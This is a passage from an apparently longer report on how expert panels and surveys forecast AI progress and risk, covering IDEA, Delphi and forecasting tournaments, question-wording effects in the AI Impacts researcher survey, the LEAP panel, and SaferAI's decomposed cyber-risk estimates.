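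The effect of discussion on disagreement is clearer for the quantities that the trial's planners needed, such as the probability that the new test would be positive in a patient whom the standard test never diagnosed. For this probability, one expert gave a vague distribution, another favoured values below 50%, and another favoured values above 50%. Both linear pools were vague. The group agreed on a narrower distribution with a single peak, similar to one member's initial distribution. Nobody knew the true value, so no score could show whether the experts had learnt something or had just stopped disagreeing.

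### IDEA on reefs and world events

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked volunteers to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef in the coming months, such as wind speed, the catch of coral trout and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, which held their discussions by email. Participants answered in the four-step format, and the researchers rescaled their ranges to 80% intervals. To get each group's interval, they used a form of quantile averaging, averaging the members' lower bounds and upper bounds separately. The true values became known for 13 of the questions.

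Before the discussion, the median group's intervals contained 9 of the 13 answers (69%). The median individual did equally well with intervals of about the same width. Averaging bounds doesn't widen the result when people disagree, so it could not correct their overprecision. After the discussion, the median group's intervals contained 10 of the 13 answers (77%) and were no wider. The number of answers contained rose by one in four groups, fell by one in one group, and stayed the same in three. Best estimates became slightly more accurate in six of the eight groups.

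The rise in the hit rate is encouraging because informativeness did not fall. But the gain is one question in thirteen, and all eight groups answered the same questions, so one useful argument about one question could account for much of it. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but no group simply answered twice without discussion, so they could not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again. Larger groups did not help. The average of all 58 people who finished had a hit rate of 69% both before and after the discussion.

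IDEA was also tested for longer in the geopolitical forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, giving a probability and a range around it. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that the method performed well compared with both an equally weighted linear pool and a prediction market.

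In the 2018 analysis of the tournament data, Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion, and that their ranges became narrower. The ranges can't have a hit rate, though, because people can observe only whether an event happens, not its "true" probability. This trial also lacked a group that answered twice without discussion.

### Delphi groups and forecasting teams

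Delphi has the longest record of comparison with formulas. In the past studies counted by Rowe and Wright (1999) in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Delphi groups beat a statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. If the two methods were equally likely to win, Delphi would win at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons only about once in 150 times. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won 5, lost 1 and tied 2.

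Counting wins gives a tiny study as much influence as a large one and doesn't measure interval widths. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, there are few validation studies, and their reports often leave out relevant conditions. When Graefe and Armstrong dropped two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates, Delphi's lead over discussion groups fell to 3 wins against 1, with 2 ties.

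They also ran an experiment that randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each of four methods. Some groups used Delphi, some held an ordinary meeting, and some traded in a prediction market. The rest were "nominal groups", whose members estimate alone, talk, and estimate alone again, much as in IDEA. Each group answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

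The Delphi groups missed by 5.6 percentage points on average, the nominal groups by 5.9, the markets by 7.1 and the meetings by 7.2. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Over all ten questions, only Delphi was clearly more accurate than a simple average of its members' private first answers. The students all drew on similar general knowledge, and Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when people have different information to share.

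The Good Judgment Project tested this on a much larger scale. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that talked on a website. Over two years, 199 questions closed. The table gives first-year Brier scores for forecasters with no probability training, grouped by when they made the forecast.

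| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

On Brier's original scale, which the project used, answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.50. Seeing other people's numbers helped these forecasters only a little. Working in a team helped a lot after the first week, probably because members shared news and explained their reasoning. Those who commented more were somewhat more accurate. Team members had extra lessons on how to work together, which may explain part of their lead.

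These scores are averages over individual forecasters, so they show that teamwork makes people better forecasters, but not that a team beats a formula applied to the forecasts of people who work alone. Suppose one lone forecaster gives an event 50%, another gives it 90%, and it happens. They score 0.50 and 0.02, an average of 0.26. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%, which scores 0.18, a better result that requires no discussion.

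The project used both discussion and a formula. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams beat individuals in all four years. The project then used an extremising formula to combine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. The combined forecasts beat the plain average from a control condition by as much as 60%.

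We still don't know whether discussion improves the calibration of intervals. Of the head-to-head studies, only those by Graefe and Armstrong and by the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to different procedures, and neither measured how often intervals contained the truth. The evidence on intervals comes from the reef study and the motor neurone study, which had 13 and 10 questions. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

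### What discussion repairs

The clearest benefit of discussion is that it exposes misread questions. One of the reef questions asked how many starfish a diver would see on average during a two-minute tow along a particular reef. One participant first answered 60, apparently because they had confused the density of starfish with the percentage of coral cover. They noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed their answer to 0.6. Another participant had placed the reef near the wrong town and lowered their estimate after checking. The true figure was 0.14. Weighting the answers would not have revealed why the answer of 60 was so high, and an average of best estimates would have included it.

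Even carefully written questions need this check. Government agencies had reviewed the reef questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, and the facilitator reworded them between rounds. The neurologists were also unsure what some of the quantities meant until they met. Forecasts about AI are especially prone to this problem because phrases such as "general intelligence" mean different things to different experts.

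Discussion can also reveal how much evidence the experts share, whereas a formula requires an assumption about it. For the two experts who each watched a machine succeed in two trials, the best combined forecast depended on whether they had watched the same trials. An organiser can't tell this from their two probabilities alone, but the experts can resolve it by saying which trials they saw.

For this to work, experts have to exchange their reasons as well as their numbers. Hanea and colleagues conclude from earlier research that Delphi is more likely to improve judgments when the feedback includes the reasoning behind them. They also describe an attempt to elicit probability distributions by Delphi that ran into long delays, possibly because the experts could not talk to one another or to the facilitator.

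### What discussion damages

In an open meeting, forceful people can have too much influence. Graefe and Armstrong list the usual problems, such as junior or unsure members keeping quiet and groups hurrying to a decision without considering every side of a question.

Deferring to apparent authorities would not have helped the reef groups, because neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The median man's 80% intervals contained 61% of the answers and the median woman's contained 81%, although the women's intervals were somewhat wider. Yet when participants nominated experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. This may not show bias, because the researchers did not know the proportion of men in the field, but it suggests that reputation is a poor guide to calibration.

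Panels can also discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. Suppose all five members of a panel know the same two reasons to expect an AI milestone early, and each also knows a different reason to expect it late. Together they have two reasons for an early date and five for a late one. If everyone raises only points that the others recognise, the panel will discuss only the two reasons for an early date. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues cite research showing that teams tend to neglect both information that only one member has and evidence against the view they favour. AI specialists who read the same papers would be prone to neglecting what only one of them knows.

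The most serious risk for calibration is that people converge without learning anything. Suppose Alma, who expected the milestone around 2030, meets Bo, who expected it around 2050, and both move to 2040 out of politeness without widening their ranges. The standard deviation of their linear pool shrinks from 10.4 years to 3, and the pool now gives a 90% chance to a decade both had thought very unlikely. No formula can recover the disagreement from the revised answers, so organisers should keep the private first answers.

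In the tournament data, people who took a more active part in the discussion had better Brier scores, but their ranges were no narrower than other people's. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that the narrowing came from seeing other members' ranges rather than from the arguments. If so, part of the extra confidence was not based on evidence. But members' answers were about as correlated after discussion as before, so IDEA's private second round may prevent the worst of the herding.

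### Whether agreement is a sign of calibration

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached it separately, though policymakers often find an agreed distribution reassuring. In experiments by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008, *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*), people revised their judgments after seeing other people's opinions. Their judgments were more accurate when those opinions were independent, but they were more confident when the opinions depended on one another and therefore agreed. In the 2009 journal version, the researchers suggest that people undervalue independent opinions that seem to conflict.

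Agreement also failed to match accuracy among the students in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but had the smallest average error, while the face-to-face groups reported less disagreement and had the largest error. Members' confidence in their group's answers was a better guide to accuracy, as it was highest in the Delphi groups and lowest in the face-to-face groups. But the differences in error were small. In the tournament, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable link between how narrow people's ranges were and how accurate or well calibrated they were.

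Agreement after discussion is most useful when the organisers can trace it to something specific, such as a corrected misreading or new data. They can do this by comparing private estimates from before and after the discussion and asking those who moved what changed their minds. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that opinion changes are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions have some protection.

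Continued disagreement can be just as informative. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters failed to converge on the risk of human extinction from AI even after long discussion. A single agreed distribution would have hidden their disagreement from anyone using the results, but a linear pool published with the separate answers would have kept it visible.

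## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Experts who answer a survey alone have only the wording to go on, whereas in a group discussion they may find out from the others that they have misread a question. In ESPAI, a survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts randomly assigns different versions of some questions to different people, which shows how much the wording matters. If two versions mean the same thing, the two groups should give about the same answers.

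The largest round, in October 2023, drew replies from 2,778 researchers. Sandkühler and colleagues analyse it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, together with a very similar survey from 2022. They warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill.

### Who replied

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, the team wrote in 2023 to everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues for AI research, around 20,000 people. It paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders, and 15% replied. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, was concerned about bias from the 85% who didn't reply, and suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each of them more, such as $100.

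AI Impacts says a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people were expected to get about 10%. But a sample can be unrepresentative even when the response rate is normal, so comparing respondents with non-respondents is more useful. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected human-level AI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given slightly earlier dates for human-level AI.

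Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as for all respondents.

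This makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the 5% figure, but the uninterested researchers who replied may still think differently from those who ignored the email. AI Impacts accepts that some bias may remain, and says it could learn more by paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers.

Nonresponse bias is much less of a problem for the experiments on question wording. AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions among people who had already agreed to take part, so each group has about the same mix of respondents.

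### A year or a probability

AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person saw only one format throughout the survey. Adamczewski gives the median answers to this question and to one about occupations.

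| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For all tasks, researchers asked for the date with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Disagreement among the researchers can't explain this gap. If 100 people each hold a coherent forecast and their median 50% date is 20 years away, at least 50 of them think the probability within 20 years is 50% or more. If asked for that probability directly, those 50 would have to say so, and the median of the whole group would be at least 50%. Chance is also a poor explanation, because each group had several hundred people.

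Asking researchers for a probability instead of a year roughly doubled their forecast timelines. The median date for a 10% chance moved from 5 years away to 10, and the median date for a 50% chance moved from 20 years away to 40. Sandkühler and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to everyone's answers, with a 50% chance reached in 17 years when the question asked for a year and 34 when it asked for a probability. The effect was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

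Both dates were later in the probability format. In older laboratory experiments, people who judged the probability of fixed values gave wider distributions than people who gave quantiles. That effect alone should have made the 10% date earlier, because a wider distribution starts sooner. Anchoring may be part of the reason the dates were later, since people who read "within 10 years" and "within 40 years" may take those numbers as a hint about when such things happen.

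Less exotic questions show the same effect. Adamczewski reports that when respondents were asked for the year when AI would be 50% likely to be able to do a retail salesperson's job, about 85% said 2043 or earlier. But when others were asked for the probability that this would happen by 2043, their median answer was only 50%.

If the groups hold the same beliefs but give different distributions under the two formats, the formats can't both produce calibrated forecasts. The published forecast averages the two sets of distributions, which gives a date between them but no evidence that this date is right.

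ESPAI respondents entered numbers and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers, whereas a SHELF facilitator would have shown them what those answers implied.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked another group about "full automation of labour", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It again told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The published forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for all tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

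An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know why it is so much later.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question told respondents to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, because "automation of labour" sounds like a change in the economy, while "machine intelligence" sounds like a laboratory achievement.

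The questions also differed in that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This can't account for much of the gap. Someone might give a 30% chance that machines can do all tasks within 20 years if science continues normally, and a 2% chance that they can do all occupations in the same period, without that condition. These answers are coherent only if the chance of science continuing normally is at most 2/30, or about 7%, so that person would have to think a major disruption within 20 years was at least 93% likely.

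The preceding questions may have mattered more. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a late date for all occupations, while someone who only reads the words "every task" may not think of any particular hard task.

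That might make the later date the more carefully considered one. However, researchers also estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started in it, and the median projection from those estimates reached that level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that the published forecast gave for all tasks and far from the 93 years it gave for all occupations. But the projection assumes that progress continues at its past average speed, and it comes from the same people, only asked in a third way.

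### How the dates moved

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical since 2016, so changes in the results between surveys come from the respondents rather than the wording.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to do all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question formats in 2023. Predictions for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

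Forecasts of when all occupations will be automated have moved both earlier and later across surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, the median respondent put a 10% chance on full automation within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years for these probabilities gave 40, 70 and 100. The 90% date had moved much closer, and the 10% date somewhat closer.

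Sandkühler and colleagues published a graph with a narrower confidence interval around the 2023 forecast than around the 2022 one. They warn that this doesn't mean researchers had come to agree. The interval shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, and it narrows as more people reply. Even a survey of every AI researcher, which would have no sampling error, could produce a badly wrong forecast.

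The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents. It was run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with a title calling advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The delay of nearly two years before publication is a weakness in a fast-moving field, since many respondents had probably changed their minds by then.

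### Turning three answers into one forecast

Sandkühler and colleagues calculated the date 2047, which no respondent gave, by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves. They couldn't average the raw answers because some people had given years and others probabilities. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with different choices at each step.

Sandkühler and colleagues used gamma curves, which describe waiting times and have two adjustable parameters, so they can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. When the fit was poor, their method tended to match two of a person's points and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%, odds hundreds of times higher than the person intended.

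The method treated all errors of the same number of percentage points as equally bad, even though moving from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind and moving from 95% to 100% means ruling something out. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The new curves represent individual respondents much better, but they hardly changed the combined forecast.

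How to combine the curves was a bigger decision. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Among those asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Sandkühler and colleagues used a linear pool, while Adamczewski took the median probability at each year.

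The mean and the median give very different results when opinion is polarised, as it was about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of the fitted curves was close to 0% and another close to 100%. If 55 people say 5% and 45 say 95%, the mean is 45.5% and the median is 5%. If ten people then move from the first group to the second, the mean rises to 54.5%, but the median jumps to 95%. The median curve therefore rises steeply and looks more confident, although the panel is as divided as before.

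Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, on the grounds that journalists and others had mostly reported the earlier date for tasks. The table gives Adamczewski's calculations of the years when each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The 50% date for occupations differs slightly from the published date of 2116.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
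| All tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Compared with the widely reported curve for tasks, the 20% date is 17 years later, the 50% date is 26 years later and the 80% date is 7 years earlier. A government deciding whether to prepare for full automation in the 2030s would draw different conclusions from the first row than from the third, although both come from the same survey.

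Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median. Since many of these researchers seem to hold rival views about how AI will develop, the linear pool is probably better for planners than the median. Merging the questions is also hard to defend. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to answer about either tasks or occupations, so the two groups don't represent rival views. The merged forecast is a compromise between two questions, and if one of them misled people, the forecast includes part of the resulting error.

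Adamczewski is most confident about the choice to show how much respondents disagree. In the merged forecast, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends never summarising the survey with only the year when the forecast reaches 50%, and suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

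### Questions about extinction

Wording also affected the answers about risk. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. People often give a vague risk a lower probability than a specific scenario they can picture.

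Critics objected that only a small part of the sample had answered these questions. AI Impacts replied that it had divided the versions among the respondents at random and that at least 95% of them answered some version, which settles the objection. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But AI Impacts concedes in the same reply that it can't say how much of the 5% refers to extinction, because the question also covered disempowerment and some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction.

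Another criticism is that people unused to tiny probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that a group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

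These are reasonable replies, but they don't explain why the format made such a difference. Changing the question moved estimates of dates by a factor of two, but it moved the estimate of a very small probability by a factor of nearly a million. No outcome is available to show which format is closer to the truth.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other technologists and members of the public every month and asks them to write out their reasons, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The organisers can therefore see when a member changes their forecast and read why. A change in an ESPAI date may instead reflect a change in who replied, although AI Impacts found that researchers from the venues it added in 2023 held much the same opinions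 as those from the original two.

LEAP also asks many questions that will resolve within a few years and specifies how the answers will be measured. For example, members forecast how much private investment in AI the website Our World in Data will report for 2030. They can then find out how accurate their forecasts were. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had assumed that AI progress might fall back to its slower earlier trend, but dropped that assumption by the end of the year. Someone who answers a single survey and gets no feedback can't learn this way. Over time, this learning may also make the panel less typical of the profession it represents.

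Repeating a survey doesn't remove the effect of how a question is asked. In the spring of 2026, LEAP members predicted how quickly AI would improve on METR's benchmark of software tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest tasks AI could then complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but, when asked what year the figure would reach 8 hours, answered 2030. The first answer implies that the length will more than double in eight months, while the second implies that the next such increase will take three or four years.

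The public gave even stranger answers, predicting that AI would reach 3 hours by the end of 2026 but 8 hours only in 2037. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, which would make these answers coherent. It is at least as likely that "how long by December?" made them look at the recent trend, while "when will it reach 8 hours?" made them think of a big achievement and pick a distant date. By Todd's account, AI reached 3 hours in April, so progress was already overtaking the forecasts for the end of 2026.

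LEAP's members give ranges as well as best guesses, so the institute can separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Disagreement accounts for almost all of the variance in Alma and Bo's linear pool, but in LEAP the two sources apparently contribute about half each. The LEAP pool's variance is then about twice that of a typical member, and its standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. A single panellist's range would therefore be too narrow to cover the panel's views, even if that panellist reported their own uncertainty honestly.

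Some LEAP questions have no external measure to settle them, so the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use a future vote of the panel. One describes several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asks what share of panellists will then say that the "rapid" one fits best. *Introducing LEAP* first reported the average answer as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. After critics objected, the institute changed the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

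The correction changes the meaning, because two experts can both answer 23% and disagree about how likely the rapid scenario is to win the vote. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and that most will vote for something slower, and so give it almost no chance of winning. The other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

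## Structured expert panels on AI risk

Surveys usually ask experts for a single estimate of the risk from AI. Some researchers have instead used formal protocols to ask panels about each part of a risk, then calculated the overall risk themselves. Each part should be easier to judge than the whole, and the organisers can see where the experts disagree.

### Splitting a cyberattack into parts

The most detailed method of this kind comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attacks in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. They split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and the probability of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it.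 An attacker has to complete every step, so they multiply the steps' probabilities.

For each part, the organisers first estimate a baseline for attackers without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's review. A panel then estimates how AI changes the baseline. Direct measurements of how much AI helps criminals are scarce, so the organisers tie the questions to a benchmark. They rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, the experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a gang with that system is to complete the step. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can look up its benchmark results and find the matching estimates without reconvening the panel.

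The panel follows the IDEA protocol, and the experts answer in the four-step format, which ends with their confidence in their own range. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a simulation many times. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part of the estimate from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution for the yearly harm.

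Using a single expert's estimates throughout each run preserves the disagreement between experts and produces an equally weighted linear pool of their totals. For example, if two experts each estimate four parts that are multiplied together, and one expert's estimates are all twice the other's, their totals differ by a factor of 16. Half of the runs give the high total and half give the low one. If each run instead chose an expert afresh for every part, only one run in eight would reach either extreme, and the results would understate the panel's disagreement.

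*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give best guesses for ten parts at five levels of difficulty, 50 in all, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion.

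The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty.

To check the experts' ranges, the researchers compared their widths with how far each expert's best guesses were from the group average. Experts should be less certain, and so give wider ranges, when they disagree with the group. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This tests consistency rather than calibration, since the whole group could be far from the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

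They also tested the review of the baselines by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the review catches large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Easier questions and compounding errors

Splitting a risk into steps is meant to spare experts from weighing many considerations at once. Each step is simpler to estimate and easier to match with data or a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting has drawbacks. The list of steps will leave out some routes to harm that an expert's overall judgment might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different methods of attack, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any real method.

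Errors also multiply. Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The total loss is $10 million a year. A panel that overestimates each of the four numbers by 25% will get $24.4 million.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose an estimate is the product of four numbers, each with lognormal errors and a 90% interval from half to twice the best guess. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the product runs from a quarter of the best guess to four times it. If they are perfectly correlated, it runs from a sixteenth to sixteen times. Splitting the estimate into four parts therefore helps only if estimating the product directly would be less accurate than this, which is plausible for a factor of four but less so for a factor of sixteen.

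The simulation can't correct input intervals that are too narrow. If each of the four intervals should have allowed for a factor of three instead of two, the total should allow for a factor of nine even if the errors are unrelated.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed these difficulties. Most current risk models treat their parts as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links is laborious, because five parts have 10 possible pairs and ten parts have 45. Participants doubted that finer detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can make the result look more accurate than it is.

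SaferAI's method accounts for some of these links. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they use the benchmark task to gauge how capable the AI system is. But the method does not link the probability of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more attackers.

### How two groups read the same benchmark

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that shows how one judgment could affect every part of a quantitative risk estimate. The researchers asked experts about only one step, creating malware for an attack on a large company, and told them that a gang without AI succeeds 25% of the time. The benchmark tasks were five hacking puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

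Seven experts in two groups answered all the questions, but the organisers excluded two of the experts for misreading what they were asked. For an AI system that could solve the fourth puzzle, the remaining experts' first estimates averaged 52% in one group and 34% in the other. After the discussion, the averages were 58% and 33%. Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25.

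The first group argued that many gangs lack technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that developing real malware is much messier than solving a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. The question was narrow, but the experts had to judge what success on a puzzle means for real crime. The same judgment comes up in almost every part of the ransomware model. An expert who gets it wrong will probably err in the same direction throughout, so the factor of sixteen is more relevant than the factor of four.

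Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. An organiser could test for this by giving different experts the puzzles in different orders.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Another way to split a risk is to ask how large it would be in different scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

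| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Readers can combine these figures with their own forecasts of the speed of AI progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, ignoring anything in between, would estimate the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The table doesn't show that speeding up AI would itself multiply the risk by five, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways. But the panellists' written reasons support a causal link, since both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

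Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion for 2025. Even after the FBI publishes the 2026 figure, the institute won't know until 2030 which forecast to score.

The institute's 2025 study of AI and epidemics also split the problem in two, asking experts to forecast the risk of an epidemic given a certain AI capability and the date when AI would have that capability. If the capability arrives earlier than forecast, an analyst can correct the date and keep the conditional risk. Analysts can check the date within years, but checking a small yearly risk of an epidemic would take decades. Murray and colleagues point out, however, that the lack of biological attacks in recent years makes a very high starting risk implausible.

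LEAP also asked about less extreme events in this wave. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The question was precise enough to resolve, but it excluded an event that many people would consider the kind of restriction it was about.

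### MIT's ranking of 24 risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each risk, they distributed probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures.

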